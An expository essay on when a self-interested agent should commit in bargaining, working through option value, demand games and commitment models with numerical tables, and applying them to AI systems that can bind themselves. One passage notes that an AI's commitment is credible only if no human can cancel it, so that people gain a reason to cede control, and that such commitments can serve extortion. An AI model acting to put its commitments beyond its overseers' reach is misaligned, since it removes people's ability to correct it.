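# When to Commit in Bargaining: The Option Value of Waiting for an Agent Unsure of Its Counterparts

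## Bargaining, binding commitments and the question of when to commit

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step by which a bargainer removes or penalises some of its own later choices, usually to change what the other side will do. For example, a buyer might sign away the right to pay more than a certain price, or a legislature might forbid its negotiators to concede a point. Should an agent that cares only about its own ends bind itself before it knows whom it faces? An early commitment may settle the bargain on the agent's terms, or it may conflict with a demand that its counterpart has already locked in. If the agent waits, it can adapt to the counterpart it finds, but the counterpart may have fixed the terms by then. Economists and strategists have worked on parts of this question since the 1950s. AI safety researchers have taken it up more recently because AI systems may come to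 have ways of binding themselves that people lack.

### Bargaining problems

An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if no available alternative would make one side better off without making another worse off. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni calls a situation a "bargaining problem" when several agents have different preferences over the efficient outcomes. Two people dividing a sum of money face such a problem. Every division that hands out all the money is efficient, and the two people rank those divisions in opposite orders.

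In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied cases where more for one side means less for the other, rather than the search for mutually profitable adjustments. One example is two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. In such cases, some range of outcomes is better for both sides than no agreement. Each side would accept any outcome in that range rather than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other, so the range gives neither side a reason to stop at any particular point. A bargainer concedes when it thinks the other side will not.

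The Prisoner's Dilemma poses a different problem from bargaining. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with less than if they had cooperated. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, and they can achieve it if each makes a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other makes the same promise. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this solution does not carry over to bargaining, where the players may insist on different efficient outcomes. More capable agents can build the technology to enforce conditional promises, but greater capability is not guaranteed to resolve a dispute between agents with different aims.

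The game of Chicken is the standard simple model of such a dispute. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each driver's best outcome is to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, and the worst is a crash. Each driver should therefore do the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyses a game with nearly the same structure. Two players stand near an asset worth V, and each decides independently whether to claim it or defer. A lone claimant gets V, a player who defers gets nothing, and two claimants fight and each lose c. The game has three Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. In two of them, one player claims and the other defers. In the third, each claims with probability V/(V + c), which leaves the other indifferent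 between claiming and deferring and gives both an expected payoff of zero. With Myerson's suggested values of V = 99 and c = 1, each player in this third equilibrium claims 99 per cent of the time, and they fight about 98 per cent of the time.

The payoffs do not determine which of the three equilibria the players will reach. Myerson, following Schelling, explains the outcome by shared expectations. If custom makes one player the owner, both expect the owner to claim and the other to defer, and neither gains by doing otherwise. Without such a custom, players need another way to settle who defers, and one of them may try to do so by making a commitment that the other can see.

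Chicken offers only two moves, but in a demand game each side names the share it wants. If the two demands fit within the total, each side gets what it named. If they exceed the total, they are incompatible, and if neither side backs down, the result is conflict: a strike, a lawsuit, a war, or any other failure to agree that leaves both sides worse off than some agreement they could have reached. Work on demand games goes back to the mathematician John Nash. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) derived a solution to bargaining in two ways, from axioms about what a solution should look like and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses a strategy independently.

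### How losing a choice can help

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which penalize some actions, from "hard" ones, which remove them, as when a general burns the boats his army would need to retreat. An agent can use some devices alone, but others, such as legal contracts, need the consent of several agents. A commitment can also be unconditional ("I will take no less than half") or conditional on what others do.

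Two further properties matter for timing. A commitment is credible if the counterpart has good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out, and irrevocable if the agent cannot undo it. A commitment may have either property without the other. For example, a secret, unbreakable instruction is irrevocable but not credible, so it puts no pressure on anyone.

Schelling argued that, contrary to common sense, a bargainer is often stronger for having fewer options, and that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His main illustration is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose he then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price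 would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If he shows the seller the bet, the price is $16,000 unless the seller refuses out of spite. The buyer gets the price he wanted by making every higher price worse for himself.

The device works by passing the last decision to the seller, who can take the offer or lose the sale. Schelling noticed a weakness in it. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A bet that the parties can renegotiate is a penalty of uncertain size, well short of an irrevocable commitment. Union leaders use a rougher version of this tactic when they persuade their members that management could easily pay $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less. This takes away some of the leaders' own authority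 to settle, and management faces a strike that the union's negotiators can no longer prevent.

To isolate the logic, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each party knows the lowest or highest price the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, so an offer binds its author on signature but the counterpart learns of it only on delivery. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if their prices differ there is no sale. Committing early therefore helps only a party whose offer arrives before the counterpart commits, or whose counterpart chooses not to commit.

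In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he had thought of the principle as "the idea of commitment" while a graduate student, and had then seen it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. But in the 1956 essay he called it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most of the methods they do have are ambiguous or only occasionally available, and one side is often better placed to use them than the other.

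### What an agent may not know

An agent can be unsure of its counterpart in two ways, and a remedy for one need not touch the other.

The first concerns private facts, such as how much the counterpart values the thing in dispute, how long it could hold out, and how likely it would be to win a fight. Two sides on the brink of war might prefer to divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning rather than fight. The deal can fail because each has a motive to exaggerate its strength and neither can check the other's claim. Better evidence would help. For example, audited accounts can prove a firm's costs, and a doctor can vouch for someone's health.

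A bargainer can be uncertain about its counterpart's strategy even when it knows the counterpart's circumstances and preferences. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to twenty, and whose seller knows this, but who declares that as a matter of tactics he will not go above sixteen. The buyer has not lied about his circumstances, but the seller does not know what he will do, and the buyer may not know either. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) makes the idealising assumption that each side fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. An agent with that knowledge could still not know whether its counterpart has bound itself, or to what. It could also not know the counterpart's disposition, meaning how the counterpart would behave in a given case, such as whether it would give way to a commitment it sees.

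Clever agents can end up in conflict even though, in hindsight, some agreement would always have left both sides better off. DiGiovanni (2023) argues that a strategy can be the best one available given what an agent knew when it chose, and still lead to an outcome both sides regret. For example, an agent that thinks its counterpart will probably back down may find a high demand worth the risk. DiGiovanni also points out that an agent that removes its uncertainty before making a demand loses the chance to influence the bargain by committing. This drawback makes it hard to decide when to commit, and it applies most clearly to learning what the counterpart has committed to.

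*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) follows an established division of the causes of failed cooperation into information problems and commitment problems. A commitment problem in this sense is an inability to make credible promises, and the remedy is a device that restricts the agents' actions or penalises them for breaking their word. The term can mislead when applied to a demand game, where both sides can commit credibly and the danger is that they commit to incompatible demands.

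### A division of 100 units

Suppose an agent and its counterpart have 100 units to divide. Before they bargain, each may bind itself irrevocably to demand 40, 50 or 60, or it may wait. If the demands they end up with total 100 or less, each side receives what it demanded and any remainder is wasted. If they total more, the result is conflict, in which neither side gets any of the 100 units and each loses 20 units it already had. The table gives the agent's result first and the counterpart's second.

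| | Counterpart demands 40 | Counterpart demands 50 | Counterpart demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Agent demands 50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | −20, −20 |
| **Agent demands 60** | 60, 40 | −20, −20 | −20, −20 |

The three efficient outcomes of the nine are those in which the demands total exactly 100, and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. An agent that waits can still make any of the three demands, so if it finds that the counterpart has bound itself to 60, it can take 40 and avoid the loss. An agent that has bound itself to 60 can no longer adjust, and its result depends on whether the counterpart is free and willing to take 40. The agent does not know in advance whether the counterpart has already committed, will yield to a commitment it sees, or will refuse an unequal split even if refusing leaves it worse off.

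### Why the question arises for AI systems

AI systems might come closer than people do to Schelling's imagined culture of unbreakable oaths, because a program's future conduct depends on code that it or its owner may be able to change and that others may be able to inspect. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of an AI that commits itself by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. It also counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, consider agents that can verify each other's source code. This transparency could help agents avoid bargaining failures, but it could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting.

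The Center's agenda includes a case almost identical to that of the crossed letters. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each can confirm the other's commitment only after a delay, which may be called the verification lag, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene to cancel it. An owner who can overrule the system is like the third party in the house-buyer's bet, because the counterpart can ask the owner for a release. The paper warns that people who want credible commitments will therefore have a reason to delegate more to AI agents and keep less control themselves. Its examples also show that credible commitments can serve extortion as well as cooperation. For instance,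 a hacker who could credibly promise to restore a victim's data on payment would collect more ransoms.

### Before bargaining and during it

"Commit" can mean making a final demand or taking an earlier step that shapes it. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) separates these meanings by dividing the interaction between two AI agents into phases before and after a time T.

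The agents bargain after T, the first moment at which both know which single program the other has committed to. An agent's program is the procedure it chose beforehand for how to bargain, and it can take the counterpart's program into account. During bargaining, each agent credibly reports its demands and what it would do if bargaining failed, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Bargaining ends when the agents agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones.

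An agent therefore makes its commitments before T, when it can do three kinds of thing. It can credibly bind itself to constraints on its program, even to the point of fixing a single program. It can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the counterpart's commitments. It can also prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to commit. The constraints can be loose. For example, an agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor, or it might write a norm of impartial bargaining into an auditable model spec (the document that sets out how an AI model should behave) and decide its actual demand later.

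In these terms, an agent that waits spends longer in the first phase, learning and preparing, but still commits to a program by T. In the example of the 100 units, an agent that binds itself to 60 at once ends this phase in a single step.

DiGiovanni's model is deliberately simplified. All commitments are fully credible, the agents have no private information, and only two interact at a time, so neither has a reputation with others to protect. The model also omits the choices of the AIs' developers. But it does not require the agents to commit simultaneously, maximise expected utility or have accurate beliefs about each other, so they may not reach a Nash equilibrium. This makes the model suitable for studying an agent unsure of its counterpart, since an agent in equilibrium would already have predicted its counterpart's choice correctly.

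Writers give four broad answers to what an agent should do before T. The first is that a self-interested agent should usually wait, because keeping its choices open until it has learned more about the counterpart is itself valuable (the option value of waiting). The second is that the agent should commit first, because binding itself early can shape the counterpart's choice, an influence it would lose by waiting. The third is that it should refuse to look at the counterpart's commitments before making its own, so that the counterpart has less to gain by committing against it. The fourth is that it should commit early to a procedure whose demands depend on what the counterpart has committed to.

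## The case for waiting

The self-interested case for waiting begins with decisions that involve no counterpart. In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of delaying a choice between a reversible step and an irreversible one when the decision-maker expects to learn more later. Much of their reasoning also applies to an agent that does not yet know whom it will bargain with.

### Irreversible choices under uncertainty

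A government that owns a forest might have to choose between clearing it for farming now and leaving it standing. If it waits, it can still clear the forest next year, but it cannot undo the clearing. It can predict the income from farming fairly well but knows much less about the value of the forest, which may contain species that nobody has studied. Under the usual cost-benefit rule, it would choose whichever has the higher expected value, farming or preservation.

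Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), found that this rule undervalues keeping the forest. It treats the choice as now or never, although a government that keeps the forest this year can choose again next year, when it may know what the forest contains. Arrow and Fisher called this missing value "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's aversion to risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

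*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) makes the definition exact with a two-period model. In the first period, a decision-maker either develops a piece of land or preserves it. At the start of the second, they learn what each use will be worth, and they can choose again if they preserved the land. Fisher compares this decision-maker with one who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average and decides for both periods at the start. If both preserve the land in the first period, the difference between their expected benefits is the quasi-option value.

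The same comparison applies to any lone decision-maker. Let a stand for an act, s for the state of the world, and u(a, s) for the value of the act in that state. The value of learning the state before choosing is

E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E means the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. To get the first term, find the best act in each state and then average the results. To get the second, average the results of each act over all the states and then take the best of those averages.

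This difference is never negative. A person who learns the state first can still choose the act that would have been best without that knowledge, so they never have to do worse, and in some states they may find a better act. Fisher derives the result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions. It holds as long as the information is free and waiting for it doesn't change anything about the world.

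The argument does not assume that the decision-maker is cautious. Fisher allows the benefits to be sums of money, so someone who cares only about the average sum would still gain by waiting. But waiting has no value in this model unless the decision-maker learns something while still free to act on it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory now or later has something like a financial option, because it can choose whether to pay a fixed price for an asset of uncertain value. In their example, which Fisher sets out, a factory costs 900 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 for good, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds now, it can expect revenue worth 1,100 and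 a profit of 200, so under the usual rule it should build.

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises. It makes 750 if it builds and nothing if it doesn't. The average is 375, which is worth about 341 today. Building at once would also be profitable, but waiting is worth 141 more.

That gain of 141 combines a loss from delay with a gain from learning the price. If the firm waited a year but learned nothing about the price, it would expect a profit of 200 a year later, worth 182 today. Delay alone therefore costs it 18, and learning the price adds 159. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from quasi-option value, contrary to Fisher's argument that the two are formally equivalent. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that the firm waits, here 159. In this example, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the 141 left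 after subtracting the cost of delay. The firm should wait whenever Dixit and Pindyck's measure is above zero. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, because the learning may be worth less than the delay costs.

Neither measure has a typical size. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how to value the forest. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger value when they surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Giving up a year in which to learn more cost over 75 per cent of what respondents would pay on average for the improvement.

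### A counterpart of unknown disposition

An agent can apply this reasoning to bargaining if it treats its counterpart's conduct as an uncertain fact. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom DiGiovanni quotes in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, views other agents' acts this way. Like natural disasters, they are facts about which an agent has beliefs of varying strength. The states in the formula are then the kinds of counterpart the agent might face, and the acts are the demands it might commit to.

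Take the division of 100 units again, in which each side loses 20 if their demands are incompatible. Suppose 20 per cent of possible counterparts have committed to demanding 60 and another 20 per cent to demanding 50. The remaining 60 per cent are responsive, meaning they have not committed and will give way to a commitment they see. The agent knows these proportions but not which kind of counterpart it has met. The table shows its payoff against each kind and its average payoff.

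| Agent's choice | Counterpart committed to 60 (20%) | Counterpart committed to 50 (20%) | Responsive counterpart (60%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind early to 60 | −20 | −20 | 60 | −4 − 4 + 36 = 28 |
| Bind early to 50 | −20 | 50 | 50 | −4 + 10 + 30 = 36 |
| Bind early to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 + 8 + 24 = 40 |
| Wait; responsive counterparts claim 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 8 + 10 + 24 = 42 |
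| Wait; responsive counterparts split evenly | 40 | 50 | 50 | 8 + 10 + 30 = 48 |

An agent that commits to demanding 60 does very well against responsive counterparts but ends up in conflict with the other 40 per cent. If it commits to demanding 40, it avoids conflict entirely but gets only 40 from counterparts that would have given it 50 or 60. Demanding 40 is still the best of the three early commitments.

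An agent that waits gets 40 against a counterpart committed to 60, and 50 against one committed to 50. If the agent has not committed, a responsive counterpart may claim 60, which leaves the agent with 40, or it may agree to an even split. Waiting is better than the best early commitment by 2 units if the responsive counterpart claims 60, and by 8 if it agrees to an even split.

To see where these gains come from, suppose the agent could learn which kind of counterpart it faced and still commit before a responsive one acted. It would get 40 and 50 from the two committed kinds and 60 from the responsive kind, for an average of 8 + 10 + 36 = 54. Without that knowledge it can average at most 40, so the information is worth 14.

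An agent that waits does not gain the full 14, because it no longer influences what a responsive counterpart chooses. If responsive counterparts claim 60, the agent gets 40 from each of them instead of 60, so it loses 20 units in 60 per cent of cases, or 12 on average. If they split evenly, it loses 10 units in each of those cases, or 6 on average. Waiting therefore yields 40 + 14 − 12 = 42 if they claim 60 and 40 + 14 − 6 = 48 if they split evenly.

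This calculation has the same form as the one for the factory. By waiting, the firm learned the price but lost some revenue, while the bargaining agent learns about its counterpart but loses some influence. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that Arrow and Fisher's option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. The example fits this pattern, since the agent gains 2 or 8 from information that would be worth 14 if getting it involved no loss of influence.

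The smaller gain comes entirely from the 20 per cent of counterparts committed to 50, from whom the agent gets 10 more by waiting than by binding itself to 40. It gets 40 from the rest either way, whether they are committed to 60 or are responsive and claim 60. In this unfavourable case, the argument for waiting over a cautious early commitment is therefore weak. The argument for waiting over a demand of 60 is much stronger, because the agent expects 14 more units even if every responsive counterpart takes advantage of the delay.

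The agent also needs less information than the figure of 14 suggests. To get the results in the last two rows, it only has to see whether the counterpart has committed and to what, and a counterpart that has committed to 60 usually wants the agent to know. The agent does not have to work out how an uncommitted counterpart would have reacted to pressure, which is much harder to observe.

### What makes waiting more valuable

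Information is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose every counterpart had committed to 60. The agent could bind itself to 40 immediately and do as well as it would by waiting. If every counterpart were responsive, the agent should bind itself to 60, since it would get only 40 or 50 by waiting. Waiting is most useful when the agent might meet counterparts that call for different demands and cannot yet tell them apart.

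In the example, whether waiting is better than committing depends on the share of counterparts that are responsive. Suppose that this share changes while the rest remain evenly divided between commitments to 60 and to 50. If responsive counterparts claim 60 from an agent that waits, waiting is better as long as they make up less than 75 per cent of the total. If they split evenly with the agent instead, the threshold rises to about 87 per cent. An agent that is confident its counterpart will yield therefore has little reason to wait, but it needs good grounds for that confidence.

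DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would have such grounds, although one might expect rational agents to be able to predict one another. An agent could study its counterpart's past decisions, but the counterpart made them with different beliefs about other agents, and perhaps with much less at stake. The agent could also use its own reasoning as a guide to its counterpart's, but agents can reason in many different ways without making clear mistakes. DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that agents who rely on similarity alone can predict only others in their own cluster.

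The harm done by conflict matters because only an agent that commits early risks it. In the example, an agent that waits never makes an incompatible demand, so its expected payoff of 42 or 48 stays the same however destructive conflict is. If conflict left each side with a gain of 20 units instead of a loss of 20, the agent could expect 44 from committing early to either 50 or 60, which is more than the 42 it would get by waiting and letting responsive counterparts claim 60. With the original loss of 20, the same commitments bring only 36 and 28, respectively.

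Making conflict worse strengthens the case for waiting only up to a point. Once conflict leaves both sides with nothing, no early demand does better for the agent than 40, which in this example never leads to conflict. Making conflict even worse does not widen the gap between waiting and that safe demand. This limit disappears if every early demand worth making risks conflict, and an agent may wrongly believe that it has a safe demand.

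### Counterparts the agent has not imagined

The calculation so far assumes that the agent has a complete list of the counterparts it might meet. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish being uncertain which of several possibilities is true from being unaware that a possibility exists. A board-game player might be unaware of a crucial rule and discover it only mid-game. They worry about AI systems that commit before conceiving of the attitudes to fairness that their counterparts may hold. An agent that commits earlier has had less time to think of these attitudes.

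They illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and an opponent who can predict her policy. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice will drive straight no matter what it does. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she knows only of normal opponents, her best policy is never to swerve. But there may also be a "crazy" type that never swerves, whatever it predicts. Once Alice thinks of this type, she should be ready to swerve if its probability is above one in ten. At a probability of 30 per cent, she can expect −3 from never swerving and −1 from being ready to swerve. If she commits to never swerving before she thinks of the crazy type, she will refuse to swerve however common that type is.

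The division of 100 units can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one counterpart in ten believes it deserves 70, perhaps because it did most of the work to produce the units, and has bound itself to that demand. The other nine are the same mix as before. An agent that has never thought of this standard of fairness binds itself to 40 and believes it cannot end up in conflict. Its expected result is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34. An agent that waited could see the demand for 70 and settle for 30. Its expected result is 40.8 if responsive counterparts claim 60, and 46.2 if they split evenly.

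The true gain from waiting is therefore at least 6.8, although the agent's own list of counterparts implied a gain of only 2 in the unfavourable case. If waiting reduced its payoff by 5 units, the agent would mistakenly commit early. It could try to correct for this by assigning some probability to "something I have not thought of", but it could not work out from that which demand to make instead.

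Unawareness favours waiting more in some cases than in others. Waiting helps only if the agent discovers the missing possibility before it has to choose, and it may not. The agent may also have overlooked counterparts that would concede more than it expects. And a very capable agent might think of everything relevant quickly and commit soon afterwards. Macé and colleagues reply that early AI systems might commit even sooner if they feared that others would commit first. They also examine how an agent might revise a commitment after learning of a new possibility, and whether a counterpart could exploit its readiness to do so.

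### Delay when both sides can wait

Waiting usually reduces what the agent gets. In the example, a delay that reduced the agent's result by 5 per cent would turn 42 into 39.9, just below the 40 it could have had by committing at the start. If responsive counterparts split evenly, the agent could lose up to about 17 per cent to delay before waiting became the worse choice. The delay can also grow, because the counterpart may have its own reasons to wait.

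Avery and Zemsky (1994), in *Option Values and Bargaining Delays*, studied how delay arises in a version of Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which two parties take turns making offers. In the basic model, the parties know everything relevant and agree at once. Avery and Zemsky kept both parties equally informed about the asset's value, but they let that value change over time and let a party wait for news before answering an offer.

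The freedom to wait gives the recipient of an offer an option. If one party offers the other 50 from an asset now worth 100, the recipient can wait, then accept the 50 if the asset's value falls or reject it and bargain over a larger sum if the value rises. The party that made the offer bears the cost of this flexibility. Avery and Zemsky found that patient parties respond by making conservative offers, which give away less option value, but the other side rejects these offers when the asset's value rises.

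The parties can thus fail to agree at first even though neither has private information. The model also has several equilibria, which Avery and Zemsky used to construct others in which the parties wait many periods before anyone makes a serious offer. In a limiting case, the wait can become arbitrarily long and the payoffs arbitrarily small.

These results support part of the case for waiting. A party that makes a firm offer gives up flexibility, and the other side gains some because it can answer later. But the results also show how two parties that each value flexibility can waste most of what they have to share. The parties in the model, however, are waiting for news about an asset, not about each other. An agent unsure of its counterpart's commitments might need much less time, since it can stop waiting as soon as it has seen them.

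### Where the analogy with nature fails

The proof that free information never hurts compares an informed and an uninformed choice among the same acts, with the same states, probabilities and payoffs, so it assumes that waiting to learn more does not change any of these. This holds when a government studies a forest before deciding what to do with it, because the study does not make the forest less valuable. In bargaining, a counterpart may notice that the agent is waiting and act differently, so the proof no longer guarantees that waiting is at least as good as committing now.

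Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD chapter notes that governments that wait for better climate science may avoid wasting money they cannot recover, but that irreversible warming continues in the meantime. Similarly, an agent that waits loses the chance to commit first once its counterpart has irrevocably committed. Firms whose rivals respond to their investments face a related tradeoff between the option value of waiting and the strategic benefits of early commitment (Smit and Trigeorgis, *R&D Option Strategies*).

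The three-type calculation allows for only one reaction to waiting: responsive counterparts may claim 60 from an agent that has not committed. It assumes that the other counterparts make the same demands whatever the agent does. DiGiovanni points out that a counterpart may instead set harder terms for an agent that looked at the counterpart's commitment before choosing. Suppose that responsive counterparts claim 60 and that those committed to 50 would also demand 60 from an agent that had looked. The agent would then get 40 from every counterpart by waiting, the same as if it had bound itself to 40 at the start.

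## The case for committing first

An agent that can expect only 40 from waiting loses nothing by committing to 40 now, and it might do better by committing to 60. Committing now gives it influence that it would lose by waiting, but also risks conflict. Whether the influence is worth that risk depends largely on how many counterparts have already committed.

### How rare committed counterparts must be

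Take the three-type calculation without the counterparts bound to an even split, and suppose that a share p of counterparts has already bound itself to 60 while the rest are responsive. An agent that binds itself to 60 loses 20 against each committed counterpart and gets 60 from each responsive one, so on average it gets

−20p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 80p

An agent that waits gets 40 from committed counterparts, and also from responsive ones if they claim 60 from an agent that has not committed. Binding early to 60 yields 60 − 80p on average, where p is the share of counterparts already bound to 60. Binding early is therefore better than waiting when p is below 25 per cent. It yields 52 on average when p is 10 per cent, and 36 when p is 30 per cent.

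Committing first is harder to justify if responsive counterparts would split evenly with an agent that waits. The expected payoff from waiting is then 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p, and binding to 60 is better only if fewer than 1 in 7 counterparts are already bound to 60.

If the counterpart has already committed, an agent that commits early loses 20 units instead of gaining 40, which leaves it 60 units worse off than if it had waited. With a responsive counterpart, it gains 20 units more than by waiting, or 10 more if waiting would have led to an even split. Committing early is therefore better on average only if responsive counterparts outnumber committed ones by more than three to one, or by more than six to one if the responsive ones would have split evenly.

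These ratios depend on how bad conflict is. Suppose responsive counterparts claim 60 from an agent that waits. If conflict destroys the 100 units and does no other damage, the agent does better by committing to 60 first as long as fewer than a third of its counterparts are committed. If each side also loses 140 units in a conflict, the limit falls to one in ten. An uncommitted counterpart that would refuse an unequal split out of spite does at least as much harm to an agent bound to 60 as a committed one, so the agent should count it as committed.

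### Attempts made without knowing the cost of retreat

The analysis so far assumes that p is fixed and that commitments always hold. Both assumptions are doubtful when the counterpart is making the same calculation about the agent. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave the first formal model of two bargainers who each try to commit without knowing whether the attempt will hold.

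The bargainers choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they reach an impasse. Rational bargainers may run this risk because each hopes that it will have too much to lose by backing down, while the other will have little to lose.

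A bargainer may well not know how much it would lose by backing down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who clashed with the government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew beforehand which way public opinion would swing. Hazare won so much support that he would have lost a great deal of credibility by giving in. The government had less to lose, so it backed down.

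Dutta also reproduces Crawford's result in a simpler model. Each side's cost of backing down is zero or, with probability q, more than the whole surplus. If both sides can back down at no cost and do so, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, q is 40 per cent, and conflict leaves both sides with nothing.

If both parties ask for 50, each gets 50. Suppose one party asks for 75 instead. It gets nothing if neither side can back down (a 16 per cent chance), 75 if only the other side can (24 per cent), 50 if only it can (24 per cent), and 62.5 if both can (36 per cent). Its average is 52.5, so it has a reason to ask for more than an even split.

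The other side has the same reason to commit. In the equilibrium that Dutta constructs, each side demands 70, and they end in conflict 16 per cent of the time. Each expects 42, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. Neither gains by lowering its demand to 50 alone, because it would expect only 33.6 while the other still demanded 70.

In this model, when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict, because a bargainer is bolder when it thinks the other side can probably retreat. When q is high, the parties may be able to settle on compatible demands, since a bargainer that overreaches will probably meet one that cannot give way. But even a high q does not guarantee agreement. For any q, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which conflict occurs with probability q².

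### When both sides try to take everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a starker conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, each side can attempt a binding commitment before bargaining starts, at a low cost c. They looked for outcomes that survive iterated strict dominance, which repeatedly removes any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. Unlike equilibrium, this doesn't require each player to guess correctly which of the remaining strategies the other will choose.

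If commitment attempts never fail, three outcomes survive: one side takes the entire surplus, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely. Two commitments to an even split do not survive because committing has a small cost. An agent that expects its counterpart to commit to half can stay flexible, accept the other half and save that cost. But if the agent stays flexible, the counterpart does better by demanding everything.

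The outcome with frequent conflict resembles Myerson's game of two claimants. Suppose that the surplus is worth 1, that two uncommitted sides would split it evenly, and that an attempt to take everything costs 0.01. If one side makes the attempt with probability 98 per cent, the other is indifferent between attempting and waiting. If both attempt that often, they end in conflict about 96 per cent of the time, and each expects to gain only 0.01.

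If each attempt at commitment succeeds with probability q < 1, only one outcome remains, in which both sides attempt to take everything. Conflict occurs when both attempts succeed, which has probability q², or 81 per cent at q = 0.9. Each side still has a higher expected payoff from making the attempt.

The table shows the agent's choice when its counterpart is attempting to take everything. It assumes that q is 0.9, that a side whose attempt fails gives way to one whose attempt holds, and that the two sides split the surplus evenly if neither is bound. It ignores the small cost of the attempt.

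| Which commitments would hold | Probability | Agent attempts | Agent attempts, and conflict costs it 0.2 | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Only the counterpart's | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent's | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.095** | **−0.067** | **0.05** |

Without a cost of conflict, attempting commitment is at least as good as waiting in every row. If the counterpart has successfully committed to claiming everything, the agent gets zero whether it concedes or enters conflict. The agent's choice matters only if the counterpart's attempt fails, and the agent then does better if it has committed itself. Miettinen and Perea (2010) explain in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* that a very aggressive commitment leaves the other side so little that it will gamble on even a small chance of the commitment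 failing.

The two sides also waste most of the surplus. Each expects 0.095 on average, but would have had 0.5 if neither could commit. According to Miettinen (2022), *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, the key finding of the literature since 2000 is that costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable even when neither side has private information.

The agent gains q(1 − q)/2 by attempting commitment, which is 0.045 in the example, so the attempt must cost less than that. At q = 0.99 the gain is only about 0.005. The closer a commitment device is to perfect reliability, the less the attempt can cost for the argument to work. If the device is perfectly reliable, the agent has no reason to attempt commitment against a counterpart that is certain to claim everything.

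The argument is even more sensitive to the cost of conflict. If conflict costs the agent 0.2, its average payoff from attempting to commit falls to about −0.067, while waiting still yields 0.05. A cost of about 0.056 is enough to make waiting the better reply. Strikes, wars and sabotage often leave a party worse off than if it had conceded everything, and in such disputes Ellingsen and Miettinen's result gives the agent no reason to match an aggressive counterpart.

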